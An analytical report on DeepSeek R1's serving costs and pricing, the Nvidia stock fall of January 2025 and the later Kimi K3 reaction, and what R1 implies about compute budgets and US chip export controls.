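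Even so, the disclosure counts against SemiAnalysis's explanation. If DeepSeek had sold every token at V3's lower prices, its revenue would still have been about three times its server costs. Paying customers were covering the cost of their own use, and any subsidy went to users of the free app. The company may still have lost money overall, since the $87,072 excludes research, training and salaries.

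Outside developers then came within about 7% of the speeds in DeepSeek's published performance data. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, a free program for running language models, did this with V3 on 96 H100s. The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, which appears to leave out the cost of the chips that read the input. R1 has the same architecture as V3, so it really was cheap to serve.

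The compressed key-value cache is part of the reason. By Zhao and colleagues' count, V3 stores about 70 kilobytes for each token of a conversation, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a chip can serve many more users at once. The serving software also mattered. SGLang's team generated output about five times as fast as with a simpler way of dividing the work among the same kind of chips.

OpenAI has not disclosed what o1 cost to run, so the share of the 27-fold price gap that came from its markup can only be estimated. Press estimated that a leading American model of 2025 cost $1 to $2 per million output tokens, or about $1.75 to $3.50 at DeepSeek's hourly rate. If o1 was similar, it cost three to seven times as much to run as R1, and OpenAI's markup was four to eight times DeepSeek's. Running costs and markup would then both be important parts of the gap. But Press counted only arithmetic,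 and memory often limits how fast a model can generate text, so o1 may have cost more to run and earned OpenAI less.

Competition probably explains much of the rest. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, but it scored far below o1 in mathematics and science, so OpenAI could still charge a high price for o1. Gundlach and colleagues also suspected that competition caused one sudden price drop among closed models, because the prices of open-weight models of the same quality did not drop in the same way. They estimated that better algorithms account for only about a threefold fall in prices each year. Prices can also go back up. DeepSeek raised its own by 2.3 to 4.5 times in late summer 2026, according to the research firm Sacra.

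None of this shows what either company spent on training. A developer pays for training once and for serving with every token, and either cost can change without the other. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3 and twice that for R1, although the models are the same size and R1 added only about a twentieth to V3's training cost. Other companies could download R1 and sell access to it without paying for its training.

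Training is also a small part of the price when a model has many users. At the volume DeepSeek reported, a year's output would be about 61 trillion tokens, so recovering the $5.87 million training cost would add about ten cents to the price per million tokens. If training had cost ten times as much, it would have added about a dollar, and o1 would still have cost almost 19 times as much as R1.

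## What the Nvidia sell-off was evidence of

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell from $142.62 to close at $118.42, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025). The company lost $589 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal a year later. Other reports put the loss at $590 billion to $600 billion. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect from one company, and Nvidia's profits depend on how many chips the world buys, whoever builds the best models. The fall was therefore not independent confirmation that the American lead had gone, although many people took it that way.

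### What fell and what rose

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, measured the price changes over an *event window*, the period around a piece of news in which a researcher looks for its effect. This window covers one trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday. The table below gives Taboga's figures, plus figures for Vistra, Constellation and Apple from *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025).

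| Company or index | Change | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | −28% | Sells electricity, with data centres as expected customers |
| Constellation Energy | −20.8% | The same |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | Sells AI chips |
| SOX | −9.1% | Index of semiconductor companies |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | Builds models, buys and designs chips |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | Index dominated by technology companies |
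| Microsoft | −2.1% | Buys chips, backs OpenAI |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | Index of large American companies |
| Amazon | +0.2% | Buys chips, backs Anthropic |
| Meta | +1.9% | Builds models, buys chips |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | Builds models in China |
| Apple | +3.3% | Spent less on AI than its rivals |

The sell-off was narrow. According to an Associated Press report in the Milwaukee Independent, 351 stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day. The index still fell because a few very large technology companies carry so much weight in it.

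Companies that supply data centres lost the most. According to *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025), the power producers Vistra and Constellation had been among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024 because investors expected AI to need vast amounts of electricity. Both fell, and Good (2025) reported similar falls at other independent power producers, including 21.6% at Talen Energy. Utilities such as Southern and Duke Energy, whose shares had not had such a boom, ended the day higher. In Europe, the chip-equipment makers ASML and ASM International fell 7% and 12%. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* said the case for owning such companies had been that more spending produced better models.

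The companies that buy the chips did much better. Amazon and Meta both closed higher, though *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) listed them among the stocks that "tumbled". Meta had announced three days earlier that it would invest up to $65 billion in 2025, and a company spending that much stands to gain if AI becomes cheaper.

These price moves fit a bet on lower demand for chips. If investors had been reacting to a loss of the US lead in AI, the American companies that build models should have fallen the most and their Chinese rivals should have jumped. Alphabet's 4.2% fall may partly reflect worry about competition, but Meta rose, and Alibaba and Tencent gained less than 3%. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, so they had no share prices to show how investors' views of them changed.

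Analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer expected American cloud companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods if they worked. Nvidia might then sell fewer chips while the American lead in AI stayed the same or grew.

### What an event study can add

None of these returns proves what caused the fall. Taboga did not adjust them for the earnings companies were reporting at the time, or for anything else. Taboga also warns against treating them as an upper limit on DeepSeek's effect, since good news from elsewhere could have offset part of it.

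In a formal *event study*, the researcher makes one such adjustment by estimating how much the stock would usually move given the market's move that day, and subtracting that from its actual move. The difference is the *abnormal return*. If a stock normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and it falls 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −3.5%.

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, measured abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, using a model that adjusts for factors including company size and share price relative to assets. AI providers and hardware makers averaged −4.6%. Among other American companies, those that had mentioned generative AI on their earnings calls did about 1.2% better than those that had not, and the advantage did not reverse over the following month. This suggests investors expected profits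 to move from companies that sell AI to those that use it.

The −4.6% is an imprecise measure of the crash, however, because the hardware group covers two whole industries, including many companies that have little to do with AI, and the six days include the enthusiasm for Stargate before the crash and the partial rebound on the 28th. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) also found a significant negative reaction in American chip stocks. Both studies show that the returns were unusual, but neither method can separate DeepSeek's effect on chipmakers from that of other news on the same days.

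### The missing week and the tariff theory

That other news may have been a tariff. American markets were closed for a holiday on the day R1 came out, but traders then had four full sessions to sell Nvidia before the sell-off. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, found the usual explanation hard to believe because of this delay. He also pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so its success was not obviously bad for Nvidia.

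Lee suggested instead that somebody had tipped traders off about Donald Trump's plan to put tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. Trump announced the plan later the same day. Nvidia and TSMC shares did not drop again after the announcement, which Lee took as a sign that traders already knew. He wrote that he could not prove any of this.

The tariff theory requires that Trump's plans leaked, because most of Nvidia's fall came before he spoke. He talked of tariffs as high as 100% on Monday afternoon, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump plans to impose up to 100% tariffs on foreign-made chips* (2025). Nvidia had opened that morning about 12.5% down, nearly three-quarters of the day's eventual loss, according to a MarketWatch story that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. Futures on the Nasdaq 100, which track the index and trade overnight, had fallen nearly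 2.5% before the market opened, Fortune (2025) reported.

Several other prices are hard to square with a tariff on Taiwanese chips:

- AMD also depends on TSMC, but its shares fell only 6%.
- Apple rose, although TSMC makes chips for Apple as well as for Nvidia, as Fortune (2025) noted.
- Power producers import no AI chips. A tariff could hurt them indirectly, by making data centres more expensive to build, but Vistra lost far more than Nvidia did.
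- Nvidia rose 8.8% on 28 January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia and other tech stocks win back some of Monday’s sharp losses* (2025). If fear of a tariff had caused the fall, confirmation of the tariff should have kept the price down, unless traders had been expecting something worse.

(The broad tariffs that Trump imposed in April exempted semiconductors, as Fortune (2025) reported, but that is no guide to what traders feared in January.)

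When Zhao sorted companies by whether they had talked about tariffs, rather than by whether they had talked about AI, the difference in returns disappeared. Tariffs therefore probably don't explain why companies that use AI gained. The test left out chipmakers, though, so it doesn't rule out Lee's explanation for Nvidia.

The delay has more ordinary explanations. According to Zhao, American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day of R1's release, climbed all week and peaked on 28 January. More than a million people downloaded the app over the weekend before the crash. Fund managers do not generally read technical reports on reinforcement learning, but the app gave them a reason to find out what was in this one.

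Some investors may have sold because of a blog post. On Friday 24 January Jeffrey Emanuel, who had worked in computing and investment, published a 12,000-word argument for betting against Nvidia. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, he saw 35 people reading it the next day, after which two well-known investors shared it with a combined 4.4 million followers. DeepSeek was only one part of his case. Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, summarised the rest, which concerned the software and fast links between chips that protected Nvidia from competitors. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called the post a "candidate for the most impactful short research report ever". Hedge funds then paid Emanuel $1,000 an hour to talk to them, which shows that professional investors were interested, though most of those calls came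 after the crash.

Traders were also poorly prepared for bad news. A commentator at the broker Interactive Brokers blamed "a wave of complacency" in the week before the sell-off, when the VIX, an index of how much traders expect share prices to swing, stood at a low 15.21. A dealer in Japan, quoted by Dataconomy (2025), said some clients were using DeepSeek as an excuse to take profits on shares that had risen since the start of the year. Shares in SoftBank, one of Stargate's backers, fell 8.3% in Tokyo, losing most of what they had gained on the Stargate announcement.

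DeepSeek probably caused most of the fall, and these conditions probably made it larger. Tariff rumours may also have contributed, but a scare about chip demand explains more of the day's price moves.

### Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips

The sellers expected more efficient models to mean fewer chip sales. Nadella replied that cheaper AI would increase total use, an effect known as the *Jevons paradox*. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because people put cheap steam power to many new uses.

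Either side can be right, depending on the *price elasticity of demand*, a measure of how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a new method lets each chip do *k* times as much work, and the price of using AI falls by the same factor. With an elasticity of *e*, people use *k*^*e* times as much AI. Each chip now does *k* times the work, so the number of chips they need changes by a factor of

*k*^*e* ÷ *k* = *k*^(*e* − 1).

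If efficiency improves tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5, use grows 32-fold and the world needs about three times as many chips. With an elasticity of exactly 1, use grows tenfold and chip demand stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, use still triples, but two-thirds of the chips become unnecessary. Demand for Nvidia's chips therefore grows only if use rises by a larger factor than the computing per task falls.

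The calculation also assumes that developers pass their savings on to customers and that the extra spending goes to Nvidia. More efficient methods might make older chips good enough, or help competing chips such as Google's TPUs. Demand for computing could then rise while Nvidia's sales fell.

Most Wall Street analysts sided with Nadella. The bank Mizuho suggested in a note quoted by Confino that lower costs could bring AI to a bigger audience, and Ed Mills of Raymond James called efficiency an "accelerant" for AI use. Their argument also depended on the largest technology companies keeping up the spending they had promised. Lee expected demand to be very elastic. He argued that the price of computing had been collapsing for sixty years while Intel and Nvidia grew rapidly. He added that reasoning models give people a new reason to buy more computing, since a model that writes more before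 answering tends to answer better.

The bank Jefferies told clients that the market's reaction was "largely overdone", but warned that DeepSeek could force American executives to justify any further increase in AI spending in 2026. Outlook Business' *Nvidia’s Stock Struggles with DeepSeek's Entry* quotes the bank calling the AI supply chain "highly vulnerable to a de-rating", meaning that investors might pay less for each dollar of profit those companies make. These views are consistent if Jefferies thought the danger was real but smaller than a 17% fall implied.

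The finance professor Aswath Damodaran was more pessimistic. According to Barchart, he thought DeepSeek had "changed the AI story" by splitting the market into a cheap, crowded segment and a premium one, and he valued Nvidia well below its share price even after the sell-off. On this view, people may use far more AI, but much of the growth would be in products that earn too little to pay for the most expensive chips.

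### What happened to demand

Nvidia's 8.8% rise on 28 January recovered about 43% of the value its shares had lost the day before. Other stocks hit by the sell-off recovered much less, with Broadcom rising 2.6% and Constellation 1.4%. By 21 February Nvidia had made up most of the fall, according to *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025). A year after the crash, its shares were 58% above their 27 January close and about 31% above their price before the fall.

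Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, blamed the fall on a misunderstanding. In an interview published that February, he said investors had pictured AI as "pretraining and then inference" (*inference* means running a finished model). In his account, they had left out post-training, which he expected to need an enormous amount of computing as developers taught models to reason. Huang was defending his own product, and his argument also differed from Nadella's, since post-training can raise demand for chips even if customers do not respond to lower prices.

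Nvidia's quarterly revenue then rose by about 86% in a year, from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, by Taboga's figures. The feared cuts in spending did not happen. By January 2026, analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to make about $475 billion of capital investments that year.

Taboga calls this the "Jevons paradox in practice". The prediction that demand for chips would fall was clearly wrong. It is harder to show that efficiency *caused* the growth, as the paradox requires. Models became more capable over the same period, and developers began selling agents that use far more computing per task, so chip sales might have risen just as fast if DeepSeek had published nothing.

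Taboga estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to different companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later, a factor of 14. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If lower prices explained all the growth, a rough calculation puts the elasticity between about 1.15 and 1.65, which is enough for the paradox. But better models and OpenRouter's own growth as a business must explain some of it. If other causes accounted for even a third of the 14-fold growth, leaving a factor of about 9 for price, and prices fell by a factor of 10, the elasticity would be below 1.

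### Whether the fall was irrational

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos a year later that there had been a "massive overreaction" to DeepSeek. Nvidia's later growth seems to support him, but investors price shares on several possible outcomes, so that growth doesn't prove the sell-off was unreasonable at the time.

Suppose, using invented values, that investors thought Nvidia was worth $150 a share if demand for chips kept growing and $75 if efficient models cut it back. Friday's price of $142.62 would then imply about a 10% chance of the bad outcome, and Monday's price of $118.42 about a 42% chance. Investors with those beliefs still thought the good outcome more likely, and it occurred. That single result cannot show that 42% was too high, because the good outcome would still have had a 58% chance if the estimate was right.

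Later growth does not show that Friday's price was right, either. Nvidia's shares had gone from less than $20 to more than $140 in under two years, so investors had already priced in a lot of growth. Morningstar valued the shares at $130, between Friday's price and Monday's lower one. It kept that estimate after the crash because it doubted that the big buyers would pause their plans.

The days around the crash offer better evidence of overreaction than Nvidia's 2026 revenue does. The news about V3's cost was already a month old, and the share price recovered nearly half its loss within a day. In the example above, that rebound would mean investors lowered their estimate of the chance of the bad outcome from 42% to 28%. A day of expert commentary on DeepSeek may have given them good reasons to do so, but many had probably sold before reading about it.

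### The reaction to Kimi K3

Investors faced a similar shock in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best that American companies were selling. Taboga compares the two episodes, using a window of two trading days for the second.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
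| SOX | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two releases. R1 suggested that AI might need far fewer chips. Kimi K3 did not, because Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, about seven times R1's original price. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a modest saving compared with the 27-fold gap in token prices between R1 and o1. In July, investors learned that one more company could supply a model of this quality at roughly the going rate.

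That is worst for companies that sell a similar product and little else. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 appeared, and MiniMax competed in the same part of the market. Alibaba and Tencent also build models, but they have cloud services and many existing customers, and their shares barely moved.

Part of the contrast comes from which companies were publicly traded. Zhipu and MiniMax did not list until January 2026, so nobody knows how far their shares would have fallen after R1. OpenAI and Anthropic had still not listed in July 2026. Taboga uses futures contracts from cryptocurrency exchanges as a proxy for their shares. These fell 5.0% and 1.8%, but they may be thinly traded, and their prices are a weak guide. Nvidia's smaller loss may also reflect what investors had seen since R1. Chip demand had grown for eighteen months, so they might have reacted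 little to a cheap Chinese model too.

The July window also contained more unrelated news than the January one. Companies were again reporting earnings, investors were already marking down semiconductor shares, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Kimi K3 may therefore explain little of Nvidia's 4.6% fall. Zhipu's loss of a third of its value is harder to attribute to general conditions such as the war or the slump in chip shares, because Alibaba and Tencent fell only about 1%.

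## Whether more computing power and chip controls still protect a lead

The chip market boomed after R1, although investors had feared the model would shrink demand. That boom doesn't show that whoever owns the most chips stays ahead. A larger budget can give a developer a head start even if every capability eventually becomes cheap. R1's low cost alone therefore doesn't prove that heavy spending on computing brings no lasting advantage, which is what people who thought the American lead had vanished took it to show.

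### How long a bigger budget keeps a follower behind

Suppose a leader spends its whole budget on training a model today, and the cost of training an equally good model then falls *g*-fold each year. A follower has 1/*k* of the leader's budget. After *t* years the model costs 1/*g*^*t* of what the leader paid, so the follower can afford it once *g*^*t* = *k*. That happens after

*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years.

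Estimates of *g* vary widely, but 4 is a reasonable middle value. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives two rates whose annual factors multiply to 4: the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, and the performance a dollar of hardware buys doubles every two years.

| Leader's budget ÷ follower's budget (*k*) | Lag if *g* = 3 | Lag if *g* = 4 | Lag if *g* = 10 |
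|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 20 | 33 months | 26 months | 16 months |

R1's low cost is evidence about *g*, and a high *g* helps the leader as well as the follower. A method that halves training costs lets a follower with $5 million reach a level that used to take $10 million, and a leader with $50 million reach one that used to take $100 million. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, call the follower's gain the "access effect" and the leader's gain the "performance effect". The follower still has a tenth of the leader's budget and, at *g* = 4, remains 20 months behind. A bigger budget therefore cannot permanently prevent a follower from reaching any given capability, but it can keep the follower a year or two behind for as long as the budgets stay unequal.

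A long lead is expensive to maintain this way. At *g* = 4, a two-year lead takes a budget 16 times the follower's, and at *g* = 10 it takes one 100 times as large. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

The formula roughly fits V3. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which implies a lag of 6 to 9.5 months. V3's actual lag behind comparable American base models was about 6 to 10 months. But the match may be a coincidence, since many of DeepSeek's chips were probably H20s, which are poor at training. If only the better chips count, the largest American cluster was five to seven and a half times as big as DeepSeek's, and the formula implies a lag of 14 to 17 months, which is longer than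 V3's actual lag.

The formula relies on four assumptions, none of which is quite true: the companies are equally skilled, neither copies the other, their budgets stay constant, and costs fall at the same steady rate for both.

Developers differ in how well they use computing power. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model design and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Needing four times as much computing power has the same effect as having a quarter of the computing budget, so at *g* = 4 it adds a year to the lag. Liang was describing how well Chinese developers used the chips they had, although Heim and Huang cite his remark as evidence of a chip shortage. V3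 probably closed much of this efficiency gap.

Copying shortens the lag, whether the follower reads published papers or trains on the leader's outputs.

Costs may also fall more slowly for the follower. Part of *g* comes from better chips, and a company that cannot buy them benefits only from better methods, which cut costs about 2.8-fold a year at RAND's rate. A tenfold budget gap then lasts about 27 months instead of 20.

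If both companies triple their spending every year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget catches up with today's best model in about 11 months, partly because its own budget is growing. If the follower's budget stays flat while the leader's doubles every year, the follower falls another six months behind each year. Supporters of export controls hope for something like the second case.

The formula also doesn't measure how much a lag matters. Amodei gave a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If real models improve this way, a tenfold increase in budget always brings a large gain. But if the gains from extra computing flatten out, a follower could be 20 months behind and lose few customers.

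### Why reasoning was easy to match

In 2024 the gap in budgets hardly mattered for training models to reason. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek's extra training for R1 cost $294,000, which is within that range and would have been affordable for a company with a hundredth of OpenAI's money.

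A company did need a strong base model and people who could make the method work. Amodei described a "crossover point", a short period when several companies could build good reasoning models. He expected it to end quickly as they raised RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. SemiAnalysis similarly argued that pretraining had become expensive and hard to improve, while reasoning offered quick gains for little computing, so DeepSeek could reproduce o1's methods faster than usual. It too expected followers to take longer as companies learned to spend more on RL.

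Both forecasts depend on models continuing to improve as labs spend heavily on RL. If they do, the ratio between the leader's budget and a follower's will start to matter for reasoning, as it already did for pretraining. If the gains run out early, a follower can keep matching the leader cheaply.

DeepSeek also knew from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that the method worked, so it could stop using computing power on other ideas. The saving might be large. OpenAI's final runs took only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024. Suppose the rest all went to experiments leading to one model. A follower that could skip half of those experiments would need 55% of OpenAI's computing budget, which at *g* = 4 is worth about five months. Skipping nine-tenths of them would be worth about 14 months. These cases are invented, and much of OpenAI's research had nothing to do with o1, but they show how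 a follower can arrive much earlier than you would expect from its computing budget.

Liang similarly said in 2024 that technology has no secrets "but replication requires time and cost", and that even OpenAI's closed methods could not stop others from catching up. His interviewer said this had encouraged most Chinese companies to follow others rather than try new designs that might fail, since a new generation of models would appear within months anyway. DeepSeek took that risk with its compressed key-value cache, then published the method, so American companies could skip those experiments in turn.

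### The dispute over export controls

R1 came out as Washington was tightening its limits on chip sales to China, and both supporters and opponents of the limits cited it as evidence. Nine days after the release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because they forced Chinese engineers to use computing power efficiently, which engineers with unlimited computing power have little reason to do. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both efficient methods and plenty of computing power. Brookings added that Chinese companies could buy restricted chips on a black market or use chips in other countries over the internet.

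Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who studies computing power, answered in two pieces, one written with Sihao Huang and the other with Ashley Lin. His main point was that the controls had had little time to take effect. High-Flyer's A100s predated any restrictions. The first rules, in October 2022, limited the combination of a chip's computing power and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia got around them with the H800. According to RAND, the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to ban the H800. Heim and Huang therefore dated real restrictions from that month, only 15 months before R1. Data centres built earlier were still running, and Heim and Huang expected the controls to matter when Chinese companies had to replace or enlarge them.

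RAND argued that DeepSeek would have struggled more if the H800 had never been on sale, because the H20, the chip still permitted, has 6.7 times less computing power than the H100. That is true, but DeepSeek might still have been able to train V3. It would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the 2,048 H800s it used. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to more H20s than that, but they might have arrived too late, and training V3 on them would have left fewer chips for research.

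Amodei argued that the controls had never been meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He wrote that a billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden, but $100 billion can't. He believed that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that the controls should be judged by whether China could get that many. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, but his distinction between thousands of chips and millions is sensible. R1 is weak evidence about whether the controls can keep China from getting millions of chips, because DeepSeek was not yet working at that scale.

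The claim that scarcity breeds efficiency is harder to settle. In two pieces, Heim argued that American companies also work constantly on efficiency, and that DeepSeek may have found its savings through trial and error on a large stock of chips. Heim also argued that if scarcity were such an advantage, the leaders should be companies with very little computing power, not one with more than $500 million of chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could train around the H800's slow links, so people who didn't need the workaround had also thought of it.

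But Liang later gave Brookings some support. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates part of an unconfirmed recording from 2026, in which he says Chinese companies have a cost advantage over American ones. He explains the gap by saying of the American companies that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability".

A shortage of chips can make a company more efficient and still leave it worse off. If controls cut a developer's computing power to a third, they backfire only if they also make the developer more than three times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Its competitors must also fail to copy the improvement, which is unlikely when the developer publishes its methods. In a 2024 interview, Liang complained of the chip ban, although he also said that more investment doesn't necessarily produce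 more innovation. Sam Winter-Levy said in a Carnegie Endowment interview (2025) that with more chips DeepSeek could run more experiments, generate more training data and serve its models more widely.

Allen told Congress that there was "some merit" to the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but that R1 did not show developers could do without large numbers of advanced chips. That seems right, since DeepSeek still needed such chips for V3 and the rules had failed to keep it from getting them.

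### What happened to the chip supply

Neither side's argument was tested cleanly, because both governments kept changing the rules. In early 2025 Amodei and RAND were asking Washington to restrict the H20 as well. By January 2026 the US government was reviewing, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

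Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in mid-July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, without explaining why.

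Beijing gave up a lot of computing power to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the H200s in Hong Kong were equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year in computing power. By late 2026, China's shortage was therefore partly the result of its own government's choice, not only of American controls.

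Critics can reply that the controls drove Beijing to this choice. Nvidia has long argued that fewer American sales mean more customers for Huawei. ChinaTalk put this argument to Amodei in 2025. He granted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought that would be too late, because the most important years would be 2026 to 2030 at the latest.

So far Huawei is a long way behind. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's total computing output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main obstacle is *high-bandwidth memory*, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly. The US government restricted its sale to China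 in December 2024, five months after reports of the plan, and RAND believed the delay had given Chinese companies time to stockpile. Huawei's 2025 chips used memory from South Korea and processors made in Taiwan. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its computing output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The controls also left a large gap for most of this period. They covered chip shipments, so a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The US government moved to close this gap only in mid-November 2026, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump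 administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Brookings had pointed out the gap almost two years earlier. The period since R1 is therefore better evidence of what patchy controls do than of what the well-enforced ones that Amodei and Heim wanted would do.

### DeepSeek's computing after R1

The best account of DeepSeek's later position comes from minutes of the same investor meeting, which neither Liang nor the company had confirmed when Zhang reported on them in July 2026 in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies while using about a twentieth of their computing power. It reportedly had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Such recent deliveries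 are hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek already had about that many H100s and H800s in January 2025, unless the company lost access to some of them or the minutes leave out older chips.

With a twentieth of the leaders' computing power and *g* = 4, DeepSeek should be 26 months behind. Its own estimate of 12 to 18 months would require *g* to be between about 7 and 20, or DeepSeek to be gaining from copying, better engineering or growth in its own budget. All of these are plausible. The minutes also give a target of three to six months. At *g* = 4, even a six-month lag would require half the leaders' computing power, so DeepSeek would need many more chips or some advantage that the leaders lack.

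Money had become a constraint too. In 2024 Liang had no plans to raise any. In May 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth $7.4 billion, and he told investors that even all of it would not pay to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He estimated that those had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the best Chinese models. Training a model that size on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would cost only about $115 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to the model's size, the cost would be about $2.5 billion, before any experiments or RL. Liang's claim is believable only if he meant a much longer run than V3's, or the cost of buying the chips.

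According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing, though he was raising money at the time and had a reason to present it as the problem. But in the question-and-answer session, he blamed the gap in post-training mainly on a shortage of high-quality labelled data. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, but he said the company had started this work later than its American competitors and could not expand it any faster with more money or chips.

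ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had also allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, equal to roughly 8,000 H100s, and that Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on them. He reportedly said that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese supplier. If the quotation is accurate, restricted chips were still getting past the controls in 2026, at about the scale Amodei had predicted.

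The minutes describe Huawei's largest system as comparable to Nvidia's in price and performance, with production capacity as the main constraint. This conflicts less with Epoch AI's view than it seems to, because Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best by linking very large numbers of weaker chips and that Huawei cannot make enough of them.

### Building good models and having the capacity to run them

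A company can match the leader's best model and still be unable to offer it to many people. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and, according to Taboga, paused new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its capacity. Kimi K3 also generated only 33 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote about twice as much as a typical model on the same tests, which puts more load on the chips.

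In January 2025, Heim and Huang expected that chip controls would have trouble stopping any single training run, but would do more to limit how many people a Chinese company could serve. They estimated that AI companies typically used 60–80% of their computing to run models, even before reasoning models arrived.

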